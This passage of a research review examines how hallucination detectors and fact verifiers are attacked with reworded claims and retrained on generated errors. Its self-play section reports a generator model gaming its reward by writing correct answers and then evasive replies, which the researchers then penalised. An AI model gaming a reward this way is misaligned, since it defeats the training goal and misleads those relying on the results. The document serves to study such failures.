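The write-up also gives a reason to check the company's figures. Tang said a judge built from GPT-4o mini beat OpenAI's o1 at checking expert answers, but the company's white paper ranks the GPT-4o mini version below o1.

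### Random edits to claims

Fact verifiers decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, much as some hallucination detectors compare an answer with a source. Researchers have been attacking verifiers for longer than they have been attacking hallucination detectors. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) used simple rules to edit claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The edits lowered some verifiers' accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points.

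*FactEval* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applied 16 kinds of edit to about 10,000 FEVER claims and left the evidence unchanged. The edits range from typos and contractions, which resemble ordinary writing, to more extreme changes such as "LEET" spelling, which turns "Scandal is a Mexican band" into "5candal is a M3xican band". The program chose what to edit at random, without querying the verifier, so this is an example of a random condition rather than adversarial generation.

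The table gives accuracy for three verifiers. BERT is an older model fine-tuned for the task, while the other two are language models that work from a prompt. Each verifier chooses among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", so random guessing would score 33%.

| Edit | BERT | Mistral 7B, with examples in the prompt | Gemma 7B, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 77% |
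| Contractions | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Numbers written as words | 82% | 82% | 75% |
| Typos | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| LEET, 50% of characters | 49% | 43% | 51% |

Ordinary edits barely lowered the scores of Mistral and Gemma, but BERT lost 12 to 13 points each from contractions, expansions, numbers written as words and synonyms. Such different edits would be unlikely to cause the same drop, especially as many claims contain no number or contraction. Something common to all the edited sets, such as a change in spacing or punctuation, may have caused most of it. Running the claims through the same program without editing them would show whether it did.

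The attack success rates in *FACTEVAL* match the relative fall in accuracy, so they may understate how often an edit turned a right verdict wrong. For BERT and contractions, accuracy fell from 94.01% to 81.36%, a relative fall of 13.5%, which is the published rate. If the edits also turned some wrong verdicts right, more than 13.5% of the originally right verdicts must have turned wrong.

Even small edits can invalidate a label. One claim in FEVER is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. Swapping characters changed the year to 1979, but the label remained "supported". Llama 3 and Gemma answered "refuted", which is presumably right for the new claim, but the test counted both answers as errors.

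### Rewrites that remove the false claim

Invalid items can account for almost all of an attack's apparent success. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 400 FEVER claims that the evidence refutes. GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B rewrote each claim in five styles adapted from the 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*. The two models saw the evidence but got no feedback from the verifiers, so this isn't a search either.

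A rewrite normally counts as a success if the verifier no longer labels the claim as refuted. Cen and colleagues also required the rewrite to preserve the original false claim. Their program splits the original claim into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as a date. It then checks that each statement follows from the rewrite.

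One claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the evidence gives 2007. Mistral's rewrite changed the year to 2007 and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. The verifier no longer rejected the claim, but the rewrite had removed the false date. GPT-4.1's rewrite kept the 2010 date, and the verifier did not reject it either.

The table shows how much the validity check matters for four combinations.

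| Rewriter and style | Verifier | Apparent success | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, leaving out details | Gemma 7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| Mistral, complex rewriting | BERT | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, complex rewriting | BERT | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1, adding unsupported details | BERT | 11.2% | 11.2% |

The first row covers 375 claims that the verifier had originally judged correctly. Mistral seemed to succeed on 294 of them, but only one success was valid. For complex rewriting, checking validity reverses the ranking of the two rewriters. GPT-4.1 got more than half of the false claims past BERT without removing the falsehood, which confirms a real weakness in BERT.

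Measuring sentence similarity doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4.1 left out details, its apparent success rate against Gemma 7B was 41.1%. Requiring a minimum similarity lowered this only to 40.3%, but just 2.1% were valid. In an audit of 400 rewrites, human annotators rejected 19% of those the validity check had accepted, so even the lower figures may be somewhat too high.

Cen and colleagues then took 40 attacks that had fooled the verifier but failed the validity check, and had GPT-4.1 repair them so that they kept the original falsehood. All 40 repaired versions passed the check, but only 9 still fooled the verifier, so most of these attacks had worked because they changed the claim.

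Sphynx's rewordings need the kind of validity check used in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), which proposed scores for attacks and verifiers that account for whether the adversarial claims are correct. The paper noted that evaluations often ignored this.

Every claim in *AtomEval*'s attack set is false, so the test measures only misses. It can't measure false alarms, such as the Paap example.

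### Whether detectors notice provoked errors

A prompt can also lead the target model into a false answer that a detector must then catch. *SECA* and *Hallucination-R1* do not test detectors on the errors they provoke, so the evidence on how well detectors catch such errors is indirect. Much of it concerns how stable an answer is when the prompt changes.

Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for when equivalent prompts produce different answers but overall accuracy hardly changes. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35%, but shuffling the answer options changed Llama 2's answer on about 60% of questions and Llama 3's on 31%.

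The researchers measure a question's self-consistency as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt get the same answer, and call the question consistent if this is at least 0.8. If a model gives one answer to nine of ten versions and another answer to the tenth, the question's self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, just above the threshold.

They then tested four detection scores, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three datasets. For each of 16 models, they averaged the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately, then did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 pairings of score and dataset, while the difference between correct and incorrect answers was significant in only 6.

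This supports only the claim that detectors track consistency more than correctness, which is weaker than Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion. Statistical significance across 16 averages is also weak evidence of how well a score ranks individual answers. The prompts were mostly shuffled versions of multiple-choice questions and were not selected by a search.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) describes a test for such cases, which takes questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly and checks whether prompts with the same meaning cause errors.

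Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors by asking the question again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and different sampling settings:

- If any version gets the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
- If none does but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the result is "expressed uncertainty", which they don't count as hallucination.
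- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation".

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, which is almost the opposite.

Under these definitions, every valid SECA success is a semantic illusion, because the target model answers the original question correctly. This is mildly encouraging, because Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that confabulations were the hardest to detect, while signals based on meaning worked best for semantic illusions. But they did not use a search to select their semantic illusions, and SECA's may be more stable and so harder to detect.

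Some of the labels may also be due to luck. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 79% chance of at least one correct answer in 30 independent tries, and one is enough for the error to be labeled a semantic illusion. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemma correctly answered about 17% of the paraphrases for a typical semantic illusion, and Llama about 13%. They showed that the paraphrases didn't give away the answer, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

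They also found that detectors flag expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of hallucination. In attacks such as those by Sharma and colleagues, many of the successes were refusals or hedging, so a detector could catch most of those successes and still miss the confident false answers.

### Errors later in a long answer

A prompt that provokes one false statement may lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web. The table compares semantic entropy for the first unsupported claim in a run with that for the unsupported claims immediately following it.

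| Model | First unsupported claim | Later ones in the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

The later claims were also far more numerous (10,900 against 2,858). Their scores were probably lower because each new sentence builds on the text so far. For example, once a biography contains an invented university, the model may name an invented degree from it with little uncertainty.

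At a fixed threshold, a detector probably misses more unsupported claims when they score lower. But Chakrabarti reports these scores only for unsupported claims, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. If supported claims later in an answer also score lower, a detector could adjust its threshold by position and lose little accuracy. The experiment also didn't use adversarial prompts, so it doesn't show what happens after a search for such prompts provokes the first error.

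### A detector built for misleading wording

Tong and colleagues designed a detector for errors caused by the wording of a question. In one of their questions, the model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, possibly because it links him more strongly with the record label.

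The detector finds the keyword that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, then queries the model again with that keyword removed. The model often switches to the correct answer if its original one was wrong, and tends to become undecided if it was right.

The second stage is necessary because a keyword's influence alone doesn't identify an error. In a related experiment, removing a keyword shifted the model's preference by an average of 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. The complete detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists that the model had the knowledge to answer. This is promising for errors of this kind, but the questions came from a dataset rather than a search. The method also needs two candidate answers to compare, so it is harder to use on open-ended questions.

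### A fair three-way test

Researchers could find out what an adversarial search adds by giving each detector the same items in three versions: unchanged, randomly reworded and adversarially reworded. People who don't know which kind of rewording they are reading would check that it preserves the label. The table shows invented results for 200 hallucinations and 200 sound answers.

| Version | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
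|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| Randomly reworded | 50 | 60 | 72.5% |
| Adversarially reworded | 60 | 130 | 52.5% |

Accuracy falls by 27.5 points. Random rewording alone accounts for 7.5 of them, and the search accounts for the other 20, or 80 errors, of which 70 are false alarms. This detector would mostly annoy users by rejecting good answers. Another detector with the same accuracy might miss 130 hallucinations, which could be far more dangerous.

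The search and the random rewording also need the same number of attempts per question. If the search tries 30 versions of each question and keeps the worst, the random condition should report the worst of 30 as well as the average. Detectors that use random sampling should then judge the selected versions again, since some of the recorded errors will have been due to chance.

Tests of a hallucination detector should reword the questions that led to correct answers as well as those that led to hallucinations. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows why, using detectors of AI-written text. One detector, based on the model Falcon-7B, had an AUROC of 0.85 on ordinary text. When the attack inserted invisible characters only into AI-written texts, the AUROC rose to 1.00, so the attack seemed to help the detector. When human-written texts got the same treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.58 and the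 detector flagged every human-written text, because it was reacting to the invisible characters. A hallucination detector could similarly learn to treat odd wording as a sign of a false answer.

AUROC alone can also fail to show that a detector is missing more texts. In the same experiments, paraphrasing AI-written texts raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer of those texts at a fixed threshold. The AUROC of one detector, Binoculars, rose by 0.08, while the share of AI-written texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%.

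Testing detectors on provoked errors requires a second version of the experiment, in which the target model writes new answers to all three versions of each question. The number of false answers will differ between question versions, so misses should be measured as a share of false answers and false alarms as a share of correct ones. Repeated attempts at the same question could supply both false and correct answers. SECA's reworded questions, for example, made Llama-3-3B fail on only a minority of attempts, so many of the other attempts should contain correct answers.

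## Training detectors on generated errors

Testing can reveal a detector's weakness, but fixing it requires retraining or redesigning the detector. Retraining the detector on errors found by a search may teach it only the patterns of those errors, as probably happened with HaluCheck.

Training also takes many labelled errors, and labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model write the errors. In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompt a model for a truthful and a false answer to each question. Their detector checks whether a new answer's activations lie closer to those of the truthful answers or the false ones. They report a 6.55% gain over a competitive baseline, but the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. The model that writes the errors gets no feedback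 from the detector, so its errors don't become harder to detect as the detector improves.

### How Hallucination Self-Play works

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train the detector and the error generator together. Both start as copies of the same small language model. The generator writes answers that a set of passages doesn't support, and the detector judges whether the passages support an answer. They count any unsupported answer as a hallucination, even if it is true.

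The detector is first fine-tuned with RAGTruth's human labels. The generator starts with only a prompt that asks for a plausible but incorrect answer to a question from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions with supporting passages. Each round of self-play then has three steps:

1. Freeze the detector, and train the generator to write unsupported answers that the detector often misses.
2. Freeze the generator, have it write new answers, and keep those that the detector catches only some of the time.
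3. Add an equal number of supported answers, which the original model writes from the passages, and train the detector to tell the two kinds apart.

In step 3, the detector earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The generator's reward in step 1 depends on ten verdicts that the detector gives on the same answer, with random sampling. If s is the share of those verdicts that flag the answer, the reward is

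r = 0 if s = 0, and r = 1 − s otherwise

An answer that the detector flags nine times out of ten (s = 0.9) gets a reward of 0.1, and one that it flags two times out of ten (s = 0.2) gets 0.8. An answer that it never flags (s = 0) gets no reward, even though it fools the detector every time. The detector couldn't learn much from such an answer, because it would never reach the correct verdict and so would never be rewarded.

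### How the generator cheated

The generator can most easily avoid detection by writing correct answers. The program labels every generated answer as a hallucination, so when the detector rightly passes a correct one, the program counts a miss and rewards the generator. Training the detector on such answers would teach it to flag correct ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore reward an answer only if it passes at least one of two checks:

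- It doesn't contain the correct answer from HotpotQA, even under another name.
- It names a person, place, date or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

The generator then began to refuse questions or answer them vaguely. For example, if asked when the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died, it might reply that the chemist was William Crookes, active in the mid-19th century. This reply passes the first check because it omits the year of death, but it isn't a hallucination. Yang and colleagues added a penalty of −1 for such evasive replies.

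They tested the safeguards on 500 questions and inspected ten outputs from each version by hand.

| Version | Hallucinations among ten outputs | Outputs that earned a reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 91 of 500 | 0.29 |
| No penalty for evasion | 7 | 277 of 500 | 0.33 |
| Neither of the two checks | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.00 |

Luck could easily explain the difference between seven and nine, but not the difference between none and nine. Nine out of ten with all the safeguards is consistent with a true rate as low as about 56%, so many of the training labels could be wrong.

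The average reward of 1.00 doesn't fit the published formula, which gives at most 0.9 when there are ten verdicts. However, 1 − s would equal 1.00 if the detector never flagged anything, so the versions without checks may have omitted the rule that sets the reward to zero when s = 0. If they did, the comparison overstates what the two checks add, because that rule alone would have stopped some of the cheating. Under it, a correct answer that the detector always passes would receive no reward.

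The checks also miss errors that misapply a word from the passages while keeping the correct answer. Suppose an answer gives the correct year of Crookes's death but calls him French, a word that the passages use for Lamy. It contains the correct answer and names nothing new, so it fails both checks and gets no reward. The generator is therefore not rewarded for writing errors of this kind, and the detector is not trained to catch them. Such errors do occur naturally, as in RAGTruth's ultrasound example, where the model attached one of the passage's date ranges to the wrong recommendation.

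### What the detector gained

In the main experiment, the detector was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The table gives its scores on RAGTruth, averaged over the three tasks.

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with human labels | 59.1 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with human labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
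| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

The detector's F1 score rose from 72.9 after the first round to 74.3 after the third, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. Yang and colleagues describe this as progress without external supervision, but the initial detector depended on human labels from the same dataset. A simpler version of the detector, which gives a verdict without reasoning, scored 78.9 after fine-tuning on those labels, and one round of self-play raised its score to 80.5.

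The reasoning detector also raised more false alarms. On question answering, the task it was trained on in self-play, it caught about 76 of every 100 hallucinations after three rounds, compared with 68 after reinforcement learning with human labels. But for every 100 hallucinations, it flagged about 38 sound answers instead of 26. On business descriptions, it caught 77 instead of 61 and flagged 12 sound answers instead of 8. A detector can get results like these just by flagging answers on weaker evidence. AUROC would help to show whether it had also become better at distinguishing hallucinations from sound answers, but Yang and colleagues report only precision, recall and F1.

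An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tested whether the generator needs to keep learning. It compared a generator that kept learning with one that stayed as it was at the start, with the same amount of detector training in both cases. The scores are averages over the 11 parts of a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact.

| Generator | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
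| Static | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

Further training on the static generator's errors clearly damaged the detector. But a developer could stop after one round, and the evolving generator's best result is only 1.1 points above the static generator's. The second-round gain of 0.6 points is small compared with the changes on individual parts. With the evolving generator, the score on one set of meeting summaries rose from 83.8 to 89.1 and then fell to 83.5, and the score on the RAGTruth part fell from 93.5 to 88.1.

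*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) argues that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. The scores on RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, which are fixed datasets, show that self-play improved detection on those datasets, but not that the detector can resist a new attack. To test that, researchers could train a new generator, or run a search like Sphynx, against the versions of the detector from before and after self-play, then compare the success rates. The original generator wouldn't be a fair test because the detector has already trained on its errors.

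### Earlier experiments with human adversaries

Before researchers used language models to write examples that would fool a model, they paid people to do it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, in which crowdworkers wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that a model got wrong, while others wrote questions without a model. The researchers then trained question-answering models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

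Training on adversarial questions usually helped models on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 6 to 9 points higher on three such tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT. On 12 datasets from other sources, adversarial training usually made models worse. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions. On biomedical questions, it got 35.1% of answers exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

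The bonus may explain part of this, because it encouraged workers to avoid questions BERT handled well. In samples of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Models also tended to learn more from a random selection of the adversarial workers' questions than from only those that fooled BERT. With the random selection, BERT's score on the biomedical questions was 30.3%. A detector trained only on the errors that are hardest for it to detect might similarly get worse at detecting ordinary ones.

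Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked whether adversarial data must be collected over more rounds before it improves a model. The model's task was to decide whether a paragraph implies a sentence. Over 20 rounds, one group of workers wrote sentences without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote about 1,000 test sentences without trying to fool any model.

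Training on ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, training on sentences written against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary sentences. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because the ordinary ones soon stopped helping.

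However, these gains were measured on sentences about the same ten paragraphs used in training. On outside datasets, the three kinds of training gave similar accuracy, and none clearly improved on the original model. Neither study found that adversarial examples generally improve performance on unrelated material, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

Self-play ran for only two or three rounds, but the round counts aren't comparable because each training stage used 10,000 examples, compared with 550 per round from each group of workers. The results for "static" training also differ, because people who faced a fixed model could keep inventing new kinds of sentence, while a static generator keeps producing the same kinds of error. The people's sentences were still better training data than ordinary data after 20 rounds. The variety of the errors may therefore matter as much as whether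 they adapt to the detector.

### Attacks that the training left out

Few studies retrain a hallucination detector and then test it on a type of attack it hasn't seen. The closest evidence comes from fact verifiers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on claims whose numbers a program had altered in six ways, then repeated the training, leaving out a different kind of alteration each time. The program followed fixed rules and didn't search for the most damaging change.

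The table shows how often the verifier recognised that an alteration had made a true claim false. The scores for the untuned model exclude replies in the wrong format.

| Alteration | Untuned | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 years" to "about 5 years" | 85.1% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| "30 million" to "10–15 million" | 82.4% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| "12 points" to "47 points" | 87.0% | 94.0% | 99.5% |
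| "3.5%" to "thirty-five percent" | 69.6% | 62.0% | 96.3% |
| "5%" to "-5%" | 27.3% | 67.3% | 98.1% |
| "3.5%" to "####" | 8.9% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Aarnes and Setty state in their abstract that the gains carry over to unseen alterations, but this is clearly true of only the first three. Training on the other five alterations left the verifier worse than the untuned model at judging numbers written as words. The result in the last row is less worrying, because hiding a number makes a claim incomplete rather than false, so a model has little basis for answering "false".

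Some of the apparent successes came with many more false alarms. The verifier trained without "about" caught nearly all the false claims in the first row. But when "about" was added to true claims without changing the number, it accepted only 54.0% of them, compared with 80.5% for the untuned model. Leaving ranges out of training had a similar effect, lowering acceptance of true claims from 85.3% to 65.8%. Training seems to have made the verifier more likely to reject any claim with unfamiliar wording around a number, whether or not the claim is true.

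Training on altered claims also failed to prepare the verifier for changes in the evidence. Aarnes and Setty tested this on VitaminC, which pairs unaltered claims with sentences from Wikipedia before and after a real revision. The untuned model judged 91.0% of these cases correctly, compared with 78.4% for the verifier trained on all six alterations. That verifier accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million, apparently because the numbers were close. Training on both kinds of data raised accuracy to about 98% on both tests, so one verifier can learn both skills if it is trained on both.

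Models that score texts show a similar pattern. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained rerankers, which put search results in order, to resist particular attacks. Training on irrelevant inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of a token-swapping attack rose from 97.9% to 100%. Training against several attacks at once gave the broadest protection. It cut the success rate of the sentence-insertion attack to 0.3%, but the token-swapping attack still succeeded 94.5% of the time. The token-swapping attack could make up to 512 rounds of changes, and the combined training raised the average number it needed from 62 to 151.

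Adversarial training can help less on new examples, even of a familiar kind. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) tests a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, using sentence pairs altered to change the correct label. Adversarial training cut the model's average error rate across six kinds of change from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original set, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one.

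### Errors that occur naturally

Tests of retrained detectors on natural errors are also rare. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests reading-comprehension models on passages with changes taken from Wikipedia's edit history. Training on altered passages, whether the alterations were natural or artificial, generally made the models more robust to these natural changes. However, it sometimes lowered their scores on unaltered passages, and a test that used only altered passages would miss this drop.

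*HalluPeer* (2026) provides more direct evidence about detectors, using peer reviews of scientific papers. Qwen3-32B created the training data by inserting errors into reviews. The detectors did almost as well when two other language models inserted the errors, so they probably weren't just recognising Qwen's style. But all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, so the test didn't cover new kinds of error.

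The detectors were also tested on 1,161 real reviews from another conference, in which annotators had found 20 errors. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B did best, catching all 20 but with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. With only 20 errors, its true recall could be as low as about 86%. If each error was in a different review, the detector flagged about 252 of the 1,141 error-free reviews, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.
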